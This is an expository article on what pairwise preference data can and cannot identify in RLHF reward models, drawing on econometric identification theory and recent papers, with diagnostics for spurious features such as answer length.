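# When more preference data cannot fix a reward model: identification in learning from comparisons

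## Reward models, comparison data and identification

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some errors in a reward model's scores shrink as the developer collects more choices of the same kind, while others remain however large the dataset grows. Econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, treats a shortage of data as a problem of estimation, and calls the question of what even unlimited data could reveal identification.

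### From comparisons to a trained policy

A comparison is one record of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate but also much longer and more cautious. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice.

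Companies usually buy such records from vendors who organize the raters. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert describes contracts that run for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and treats one of roughly $500,000 as small. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer. A five-point scale has a midpoint for ties, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had none. Anthropic's training used only which answer the rater preferred, and ignored how strongly. The choice records only which answer was better, so both may be wrong. Teams also try to draw the answers from the model they are training or a close relative. Together, these decisions determine the support, which is the set of answer pairs that the data-collection process can produce.

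To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same number to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

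Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, r = w·φ(x, y). The difference in reward between two answers is then w·Δφ, where Δφ is the first answer's feature values minus the second's. Maximum likelihood chooses the w that maximizes the sum of log σ(w·Δφ) over all comparisons, with the preferred answer first. This is logistic regression on feature differences. In a real reward model, the features come from the internal representation of a pretrained language model, which has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. These coordinates don't come with labels such as "accuracy" or "length". Developers also usually train the whole network along with the final weights, so the linear model is a simplification, but it shows most of what can go wrong.

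The fitted reward is then used to train the policy, a language model, to produce high-scoring answers. The standard objective is the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, which penalizes the policy for moving away from that model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect on the policy's probabilities. With τ = 0.5, an answer that the reward model overrates by one unit becomes about 7.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored answer.

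Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to replace the reward with τ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It then fits the same logistic loss without a separate reward model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO is again logistic regression on feature differences when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features.

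Moya and colleagues also divide the features into two groups. Changing a causal feature alone changes an answer's true quality. A spurious feature correlates with being preferred in the data but does not affect true quality. Length is the usual example, and Lambert adds formatting habits, agreement with the user's beliefs, and the way an answer begins. Length may correlate with being preferred because raters like long answers for their length, or because long answers happen to be better. Someone diagnosing a reward model needs to distinguish these cases because their remedies differ. Moya and colleagues mention annotators who prefer longer answers when the content is equally good, but their formal analysis assumes that changing a spurious feature alone does not change human preferences.

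### The logit model before language models

The Bradley-Terry formula is a case of the logit model of choice used in economics, and reward models inherit both its convenience and its limits. The psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) had treated choice itself as random. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, first circulated as McFadden (1972), the economist Daniel McFadden instead attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot see. In this model, each person picks the alternative with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility (Nobel Prize, 2000). If the unseen parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the logit form, which for two alternatives is Bradley-Terry. McFadden tested the model on the Bay Area's BART railway while it was under construction. The official forecast gave BART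 about 15% of work trips, McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. The accurate total hid these errors, and a reward model's good overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces this work through John Rust's models of choices made over time and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to DPO in 2023.

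### What unlimited data could settle

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) defines a parameter as identified if the population from which the data come determines it uniquely. For a reward model, unlimited comparison data of the same type would give the exact probability of each choice on every pair the data can contain. The parameter is identified if only one value implies those probabilities. If two different reward functions imply the same probabilities on all those pairs, they are observationally equivalent, and no fitting method can use these data to distinguish them. This is why Lewbel places identification logically before estimation.

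Identification depends on the type of data at hand. Lewbel gives the example of an experimenter who chooses a temperature and records an outcome. Even endless repetition reveals outcomes only at temperatures the laboratory can reach. Similarly, a million comparisons between long correct answers and short wrong ones contain no direct evidence about a short correct answer.

Estimation error is the distance between the fitted weights and the population optimum, the weights that training would reach with unlimited data from the same source. When the optimum is unique and the usual conditions hold, this error falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Taber (2018), in the lecture slides *Identification*, leaves sampling out of the discussion and points out that a particular function of the parameters can be identified even when the parameters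 themselves are not.

### Accuracy and length in two weights

Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and length. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the word count divided by 100. Every pair in the dataset has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and the correct one is exactly 100 words longer. Subtracting the wrong answer's features from the correct answer's therefore gives (1, 1) for every pair. Raters choose the correct answer 88% of the time.

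The model's prediction on every such pair is σ(w₁ + w₂), where w₁ is the weight on accuracy and w₂ is the weight on length. Matching the 88% requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The table gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the correct answer for four choices of weights that meet this condition.

| Weight on accuracy, weight on length | Correct answer 100 words longer (in the data) | Correct answer 100 words shorter (not in the data) |
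|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 ("reward accuracy") | 88% | 88% |
| 0, 2 ("reward length") | 88% | 12% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3, −1 | 88% | 98% |

All four reward functions are observationally equivalent on this dataset, but they score a short correct answer differently. A policy trained on "reward accuracy" learns to prefer that answer to a longer wrong one, while a policy trained on "reward length" learns to avoid it.

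More data of the same kind improves estimates only of quantities that the data already identify. The sum w₁ + w₂ is an identified function of the parameters in Taber's sense, and its standard error falls from about 0.10 with 1,000 comparisons to about 0.01 with 100,000. The weight w₁ alone has no finite standard error at either sample size. Lewbel gives a similar condition for linear regression, where the coefficients are unique only if the matrix of the regressors' second moments has an inverse. Here every entry of that matrix is 1, so it has no inverse. This is the extreme case of collinearity, in which feature differences move together so closely that nobody can separate their effects.

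Training still produces specific weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at (1, 1), while another starting point leads to another solution on the same line. A fitted weight of 1 on length therefore reflects the starting point as much as the raters' preferences. Testing accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal this problem if those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

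### Four faults behind one symptom

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model rewards length where it shouldn't. At least four faults can cause this, and they look alike from the outside.

The dataset may be too small. Suppose accuracy and length now vary separately, so that the longer answer is the correct one in half the pairs, and raters care only about accuracy, with true weights (2, 0). With 40 comparisons, the standard error on the length weight is about 0.5, so a fitted weight of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. With 4,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.05. Chance errors like this shrink as the dataset grows, although they can remain in much larger datasets when a reward model has thousands of coordinates, as real ones do, instead of two.

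A reward that the data do not identify behaves as in the table, but the cause can be harder to see than two features that always move together. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose choices depend on the reward, on how much attention they pay to a given pair, and on a default leaning towards one answer. For any candidate reward and any set of attention levels, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly. Neither a larger network nor more passively collected labels can therefore determine which reward is correct. A Bayesian prior can favour one candidate, but that preference comes from the prior. A restriction or a new kind of data can help if it separates the explanations. In the two-feature example, pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would separate them, because they reveal w₁ − w₂.

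The data can also determine a unique weight that is not the one the developer wanted. Suppose accuracy and length still vary separately across the pairs, but raters add 0.5 for every 100 words, whatever the words contain. With unlimited data, the fitted weights on accuracy and length converge to (2, 0.5). These weights are unique and describe the raters' choices correctly, but they are wrong as a measure of quality, since a false answer 500 words longer than a true one gets the higher score. A similar result follows when raters respond to a quality that correlates with length and that the model leaves out, which econometricians call omitted variable bias. Moya and colleagues split a policy's loss in deployment into two parts. The first shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second depends on the spurious weights and on how far deployment conditions differ from training conditions, and it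 does not shrink with more data from the same source.

Plain logistic regression with unlimited data gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, only causal features affect their choices, the reward model contains those features, and all the features vary separately. A spurious weight that persists in a very large dataset is therefore a sign that one of these conditions fails or that the training procedure is not plain logistic regression.

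Lastly, the model may have the wrong form. Bradley-Terry assigns one score to each answer and uses the same scoring function for everybody. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such intransitive preferences among the known difficulties of comparison data. Training then converges to scores that predict the wrong choice frequencies, even on pairs the model has seen many times. An unwanted but identified weight need not cause such errors, since (2, 0.5) in the example above reproduces every frequency.

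A compromise of this kind can get worse with more data. Rawat simulated two groups of voters, 60% and 40% of the population, who rank six candidates in different orders but both prefer one particular candidate to its near-twin. A Bradley-Terry model with a reward linear in two features, fitted to the pooled comparisons, put the near-twin first. The share of simulation runs with this error rose to 100% as the number of comparisons per pair increased from 5 to 2,000, because larger samples removed the noise that had sometimes hidden the error.

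A richer model is the natural response to a poor fit, but pairwise comparisons may not be enough to identify it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) replaces the single shared utility with a model in which the utilities of different answers can be correlated across people. It proves that choices between two answers are not enough to learn those correlations, whatever the sample size, but that choices of the best of three answers are. A developer who corrects the form of the model without changing the data can therefore remove a misfit that was visible in the choice frequencies and introduce an identification failure that they don't reveal.

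## Stating what comparisons can reveal

Before testing a reward model, a developer should write down how the scores will be used and work out what unlimited comparison data would determine about them. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires less from the data than training a policy with a penalty or ranking answers to different prompts against each other. Pairs of answers that the collection process never samples are a separate gap, because more data collected the same way would not include them.

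### Only differences within a prompt

Let p be the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B for prompt x. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant that can be added to every reward unseen may therefore differ from prompt to prompt. An amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

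A dataset with 10,000 prompts thus leaves 10,000 free constants, however many raters compare the answers.

A numerical example from Rawat shows the effect in DPO. The "prompt" is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the two "answers" are to keep the engine or replace it. At low mileage the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and at high mileage they are 0.2 and −0.5. The rewards implied by the optimal policy are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The implied rewards give the correct difference between keeping and replacing at each mileage, 1.5 at low and 0.7 at high. But they make keeping the engine slightly more rewarding at high mileage than at low, while its true reward is higher at low mileage.

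In a linear reward, a feature with the same value for both answers, such as the topic of the prompt, has a difference of zero, so its weight does not affect the choice probability. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a local version of this condition for a neural policy trained with DPO. It uses the gradient of each pair's implied reward difference with respect to the model's parameters. A small parameter change orthogonal to all these gradients leaves every choice probability the same to first order, so the pairs cannot identify it.

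Comparisons must also link the answers to each other. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the comparison graph be strongly connected, so that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. The data then fix all the scores up to one constant. Most answers appear only once in a reward model's training data, so the links come from the weights that all answers share. If raters compare code only with other code, the data give no direct basis for comparing the scores of code answers with those of other kinds of answers.

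### The unit of reward

Bradley-Terry seems to fix the scale of the reward, since a choice frequency of 88% always gives a difference of 2. It does this by assuming how noisy the choices are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a model without that assumption, where each answer's perceived quality is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s:

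P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing. Bradley-Terry avoids the problem by giving every answer noise of the same fixed size, so a reward difference of 2 really means twice the scale of the raters' noise. If a company hires more careful raters whose choices are half as noisy, the fitted rewards double, although no answer has improved.

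To recover the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer, which record whether its perceived quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal quantiles of the two probabilities. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer that passes them 98% and 84% of the time has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes them 84% and 69% of the time has the same mean and twice the standard deviation. Because each label concerns a single answer, the labels also determine the level of each prompt, if the thresholds mean the same for every prompt. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the accuracy of the scale depends on the accuracy of their labels.

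### Without the logistic curve

The inversion at the start of this section also relies on the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, replaces it with an unknown increasing curve F:

P(A preferred to B) = F(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both answers affect the choice only through one number, here the reward difference. Without knowing F, nobody can convert a choice frequency into a reward difference, but a higher frequency still indicates a larger difference.

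The data reveal more when the same prompt has three or more answers. Suppose each of three prompts has only two answers, and the reward differences are 1, 2 and 3. Differences of 1, 4 and 9 would fit the choices equally well if the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities had a different shape. A third answer restricts the possibilities because differences add up: the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Any rescaling m that turns one valid set of differences into another must therefore satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If m is increasing and the range of differences is sufficiently rich, m must be multiplication by a constant. The data then determine the reward up to a shift for each prompt and one positive scale for all of them.

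For example, suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The logistic curve implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the true figure is 78%, no Bradley-Terry scores fit all three frequencies. A curve that need not be logistic can fit them. The score difference between B and C equals the difference between A and B, so the difference between A and C is twice as large, and the curve passes through 70% at the smaller difference and 78% at the larger one.

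Kallus's result for policies needs further conditions. The class of policies in training must contain the target, which is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed limit on divergence from the reference model, and that limit must bind. The data must cover the pairs that the reference model would produce, as it automatically does if both answers come from that model. The most demanding condition is probably that the same curve applies everywhere. Raters who are less consistent on medical questions than on spelling would violate it, as would many differences between raters.

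A weaker assumption, which Charles Manski studied in econometrics in the 1970s, lets every pair have its own curve and requires only that equally good answers be chosen equally often. The choices then show which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much. The weights of a linear reward can still be identified up to scale under suitable conditions, but Kallus doubts that this extends to much more flexible rewards, which can change the size of a difference without changing its sign. The ranking of answers within a prompt can still be identified, which is enough to pick the best answer but not to determine how strongly a penalized policy should favour it.

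If a developer wrongly assumes the logistic curve, the fitted reward depends on how they sample pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the true choice probabilities, the best-fitting one changes with the distribution of answers. In the 78% example, even with unlimited data, the fitted difference between A and C is close to 1.27 if nearly all comparisons are of A with C, and close to 1.69 if hardly any are.

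Kallus tested the practical effect in simulations with 1,000 comparisons, using a mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. All the methods did well when the shift was zero. DPO's results worsened as the shift grew, while a method that estimates the curve by regression during training did best throughout. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern, although estimating the curve made training less stable. Kallus simulated the choices in that experiment from another reward model's scores, so it doesn't show how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

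### When an ambiguity matters

A reward that the data leave partly undetermined may still be good enough. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. They treat a data source as a function f from a reward to the data it would generate in unlimited quantity. All rewards with the same f form a set of observationally equivalent rewards. The intended use is another function g, for instance from a reward to the policy it produces. The data are sufficient for that use if

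f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward and R′ is any other. The developer therefore needs to ask whether the rewards in the set lead to different policies.

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. A rater who always picks the better answer gives the same labels whether the scores are 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Under Bradley-Terry noise, how often the rater picks each answer distinguishes the two cases. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair often enough to know how frequently each answer is chosen. Choices between lotteries can reveal the same information without noise. A rater who prefers answer B for certain to a coin flip between A and C scores B above the midpoint of the scores for A and C.

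By the test, the prompt-only shift is harmless in single-turn training, where the policy gives one answer and the episode ends. In the formula for the best policy, adding c(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r/τ) by exp(c(x)/τ) for every answer to the prompt, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes this shared factor.

The shift does matter when a developer combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that each model may learn a different constant for the same prompt, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. The paper adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same penalty to keep the models in an ensemble from drifting apart. The penalty gives the models a common convention but adds no information about which prompts have better answers.

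That information matters for choosing training data from a pool that spans many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to keep the top 30% of answers in such a pool. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on separate answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise choices. Its scores evidently contained useful information about prompts, even though the comparison likelihood does not determine that information. This is presumably because a network carries over what it learns on one prompt to others, but a developer can't count on that happening.

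Training on ratings as well as comparisons is safer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models to reproduce the average rating of each prompt's answers, the larger one selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than a model trained without those averages. The model without them was slightly more accurate within prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3%, so a standard accuracy test would have favoured the model that selected lower-rated answers. Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the formula doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. They would then have to judge, for example, whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof.

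Scale has the opposite pattern. It makes no difference to which answer scores highest, but it changes a policy trained with a fixed penalty, because

exp(c·r/τ) = exp(r / (τ/c)).

Multiplying the reward by c acts like dividing the penalty τ by c. At τ = 0.5, a reward advantage of one unit multiplies the odds of one response over another by 7.4. If less noisy raters double the fitted rewards, the same advantage becomes two units and multiplies the odds by 55. A team that keeps the same τ after such a change in raters therefore changes how far the policy moves from the reference model, probably without intending to.

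Kallus's remedy is to set the divergence directly and use held-out prompts to find the τ that produces it, so a scale factor shared by all prompts has no effect. This doesn't help if the noise differs between prompts. If choices on medical questions are twice as noisy, the fitted differences there are half as large, and the policy behaves as though the penalty were twice as large on those questions. Threshold labels like those of Fang and colleagues could correct this if the labels are reliable.

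### Tasks with several steps

The prompt-only shift is no longer harmless when an answer affects what happens next. In a long conversation, a policy can earn more reward by steering towards prompts with a high c(x), even if its answers are no better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem in tasks where an agent takes a series of actions. Raters compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and the usual model of their choices applies the logistic function to the difference in summed reward. The paper calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of a given length determine a reward with the right set of optimal policies.

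Summed reward can fail this test. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so every choice probability stays the same. But the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. This failure can occur only if episodes can end at different times, as is common in tasks that stop on success.

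Comparisons can also fail to identify the reward when raters are perfectly consistent. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to give −10 or some positive reward. Raters who judge segments by their summed reward prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth 11. Knox and colleagues also show that comparisons of one-step segments give no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. This doesn't affect single-turn training, which has no later rewards.

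In their alternative model, raters respond to regret. The regret of a step is the best expected total reward available from the current state, minus the expected total after taking the chosen action and acting optimally from then on. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and it is zero exactly when every action is optimal. With unlimited data, the segments that raters rank highest are therefore the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds with or without noise. In the risky example, raters who judge by regret prefer the risky action if the win is worth 11, even after seeing it lose, and prefer the safe action if the win is worth 9.

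This result holds only if raters judge by regret, which requires them to recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. For single-turn answers, the regret and summed-reward models are the same. Regret is the best available reward for the prompt minus the answer's reward, and the first term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Regret also identifies the set of optimal policies, but training a policy with a penalty requires more information than that.

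The failure with the constant bonus also depends on comparing segments of equal length. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones, and find that noisy choices based on summed reward then determine the reward of every possible step. A developer who keeps the summed-reward model can therefore remove this ambiguity by showing raters segments of unequal length, as long as the raters judge them by summed reward.

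| Ambiguity | Where it causes harm | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift that depends only on the prompt | Choosing answers across prompts, combining reward models, tasks with several steps; harmless in single-turn training | Ratings or comparisons across prompts; for combining models, a shared convention is enough |
| One scale factor for all rewards | Training with a fixed penalty; harmless for picking the best answer | Setting the penalty to reach a chosen divergence, or threshold labels |
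| Scale that varies between prompts | Training with any single penalty | Reliable threshold labels |
| Unknown choice curve, the same for all pairs | Training with a penalty, if the assumed curve is wrong | Three or more varied answers per prompt and a method that estimates the curve |
| Constant added to every step | Tasks that can end at different times | Segments of unequal length, or choices based on regret |

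## Testing whether a fault shrinks with more data

A developer who suspects that a reward model rewards length should first find out whether more comparisons from the same source would remove the fault. If so, the developer can collect more, but otherwise the money is better spent on finding the cause.

### Accuracy on two test sets

The developer repeats the same training on growing random samples, for example 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and measures accuracy on two test sets each time. The ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, while the shifted test set removes or reverses the suspected correlation. The developer can remove a correlation with length by making the better answer longer in exactly half the pairs, or reverse it by making the better answer shorter in most pairs. Raters who like long answers would introduce the same fault into the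 shifted set's labels, so these should come from a more reliable source, such as known solutions to maths problems.

| Ordinary test set | Shifted test set | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises, and the gap narrows | Too little data so far; more of the same should help |
| Rises, or levels off high | Levels off much lower | More of the same data will not remove the fault |
| Rises | Falls | Larger samples are strengthening the unwanted weight |
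| Levels off low | Levels off equally low | Noisy labels, a weak base model or a wrong model form, more than this feature in particular |

A curve can look flat or seem to rise by chance. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, and with 20,000 it is about 0.35. Training on several separate samples of each size also helps, because a lasting fault in the length weight keeps the same sign across samples while chance errors change sign.

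Test accuracy can miss a fault if the answers in each shifted pair differ too little. In the earlier example, with weights of 2 on accuracy and 0.5 on every 100 words, a wrong answer wins only if it is more than 400 words longer than the correct one. The reward model would rank every pair correctly in a shifted test set with smaller gaps, but a policy could still learn to write 600 extra words. The set should include differences as large as the policy might produce, and the developer should plot average score differences as well as test accuracy.

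D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe two other tests for the same purpose. A stratified test splits an existing test set by the suspected feature, for instance into pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. This takes the least work because it needs no new pairs. A contrastive test changes one feature of an answer and checks whether the score moves when it shouldn't.

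### A curve that stays flat

Moya and colleagues ran the two-test-set comparison on simulated data, where they knew which features were spurious. In a linear version with five causal and five spurious features, they trained on 200 to 50,000 comparisons and reversed the sign of the spurious features in the shifted set. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on the ordinary set but levelled off on the shifted set just below the 50% expected from random guessing.

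Their neural-network version hides the features from the model. Each answer starts from a quality q, a random number with a standard normal distribution, and the answer with the higher q is the better one. The causal features equal q plus noise. The spurious features also follow q in the training data:

φ_s = ρ·f(q) + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ,

where f(q) is correlated with q, ξ is independent noise and ρ sets the strength of the correlation. A fixed, randomly generated neural network then mixes the causal and spurious features into the input that the reward model receives. The reward model is itself a small neural network, which learns from pairs with the usual logistic loss and has no built-in way to tell the two kinds of features apart.

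With the correlation reversed, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, whereas an ordinary sampling error would have shrunk to about an eighth of its size. Moya and colleagues also ran a stratified test, in which accuracy differed by about 70 percentage points between pairs where the spurious features favoured the better answer and pairs where they favoured the worse one. A different kind of data, pairs of nearly equal quality with random labels, did raise accuracy on the reversed set.

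The design explains at least part of this plateau. The reward model receives only a noisy measure of quality, q, and in the training data the spurious features carry further information about q. Even an ideal learner with unlimited data would therefore give them some weight. The proof that part of the error persists in linear models also depends on assumptions about training that need to be checked separately. How often real reward models behave this way depends partly on how much of an answer's quality they can infer from its text.

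In another experiment, a language model chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and the number of employees were only correlated with it in training. Accuracy was 92% on the ordinary set, 74% on a shifted set that removed the correlation, and 64% on one that reversed it. Reversing the correlation makes a fault easier to detect, but removing it gives a better idea of the damage if the correlation simply disappears in deployment. The experiment used only one training size, so it doesn't show whether the fault would shrink with more data.

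### Retraining with different seeds

In a second check, the developer keeps the data fixed and trains several models with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new weights and the order of the training examples. The developer then compares the models' choices on ordinary pairs and on unusual ones, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones. D'Amour and colleagues use the result to distinguish two kinds of failure. If the models agree on ordinary pairs but disagree on unusual ones, the training data and procedure do not determine how a model behaves there. If every model has the same defect, the data probably favour it. Their example of a shared defect is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so retraining with another seed would not have helped.

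*Helping or Herding?* applied this check to reward models. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4% on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time, as did the smaller models. Training a policy against one of the reward models reduced agreement further, because the policy began to write answers unlike those in the comparisons.

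Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model agreed more with each other, and they overrated the same answers. A developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore underestimate how much models can differ while fitting the same data. Pretraining several models is expensive. Fine-tuning from different public base models is cheaper, but those models also differ in ability.

The comparison should use differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so that each model's arbitrary constants cancel. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and measured the variance of both raw scores and score differences. The ten models shared one language model and differed only in a small final layer, so they were less able to disagree than separately pretrained models would be.

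Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the two-weight example where the correct answer is always 100 words longer, ten runs that all start from zero would agree perfectly on the length weight, even though the data do not identify it. Starting the runs from different values would reveal the problem, because they would then end with different length weights.

Disagreement at a single sample size is also ambiguous, because a small sample can cause it too. The developer should therefore repeat the check as the data grow. If the disagreement fades, the cause was a shortage of data, but if it persists, a failure of identification is more likely.

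### Faults that the ordinary test set shares

Both checks use the ordinary test set as a baseline, and this baseline can itself be too flattering. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets of human choices: PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and an English-language part of a dataset they call COMMUNITY, with 137,000. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Every pair appeared in 20 of these subsets and was missing from the other five. For each pair they then computed

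memorization = average P(human's choice), pair in training − average P(human's choice), pair held out.

The researchers labelled each answer with 84 features, such as its complexity, its emotions and whether it complied with the request, and added information about users and models. A small neural network then used differences in these features to predict performance on training pairs, performance on held-out pairs, and memorization. In PRISM, it explained 56% of the variance in training performance, 52% in held-out performance and 39% in memorization. In COMMUNITY, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%.

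Apart from how strongly the user preferred one answer, the best predictors of memorization came from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the predictor was which model wrote them. The reward models gave higher scores to answers from certain language models, and memorized the pairs in which the user preferred an answer from a model that was usually less popular. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the gap.

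A random split puts answers from the same language models in both the training and test sets, so a reward model can score well by recognizing those models' styles. Holding out every answer from some language models, or every comparison from some groups of users, gives a more reliable baseline.

The study also found that reward models gave higher scores to long and compliant answers on new pairs, and memorized the training pairs in which a short answer or a refusal had won. High training accuracy on these exceptions therefore does not show that the fault is gone. Each held-out average comes from only five models, and the features are associated with memorization but may not cause it. A reduced run with a larger model led to the same conclusions. But the study did not vary the amount of data, so it does not show whether these artifacts fade in larger datasets.

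### Where more data did help

The best evidence that reliance on a surface feature can shrink comes from a much larger dataset. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network Stack Exchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. On held-out pairs from the same source, very early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs whose preferred answer was longer, but in only 57% of those whose preferred answer was shorter. Accuracy on the first group stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Memorization cannot explain the gain, because training used each pair only once and the test pairs were new.

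The correlation between the models' choices and length also tended to fall as the data and the models grew, though it stayed above the correlation between the votes and length. The models had relied on length more than the votes justified, and more data removed some of that excess. A developer who tested only at a small sample size would have mistaken the removable part for a permanent fault.

The effect of more data on test sets from other sources depended on what the test measured. The researchers tracked test loss, which falls as the model gives the labelled choice a higher probability.

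| Kind of test | Effect of more data on test loss |
|---|---|
| Spotting answers with inserted errors, or well-written answers that miss the point | Fell at every model size |
| Correctness in maths, code, knowledge and instruction following | Fell throughout for the 72B model; mixed for the 7B model; no improvement for the 1.5B model |
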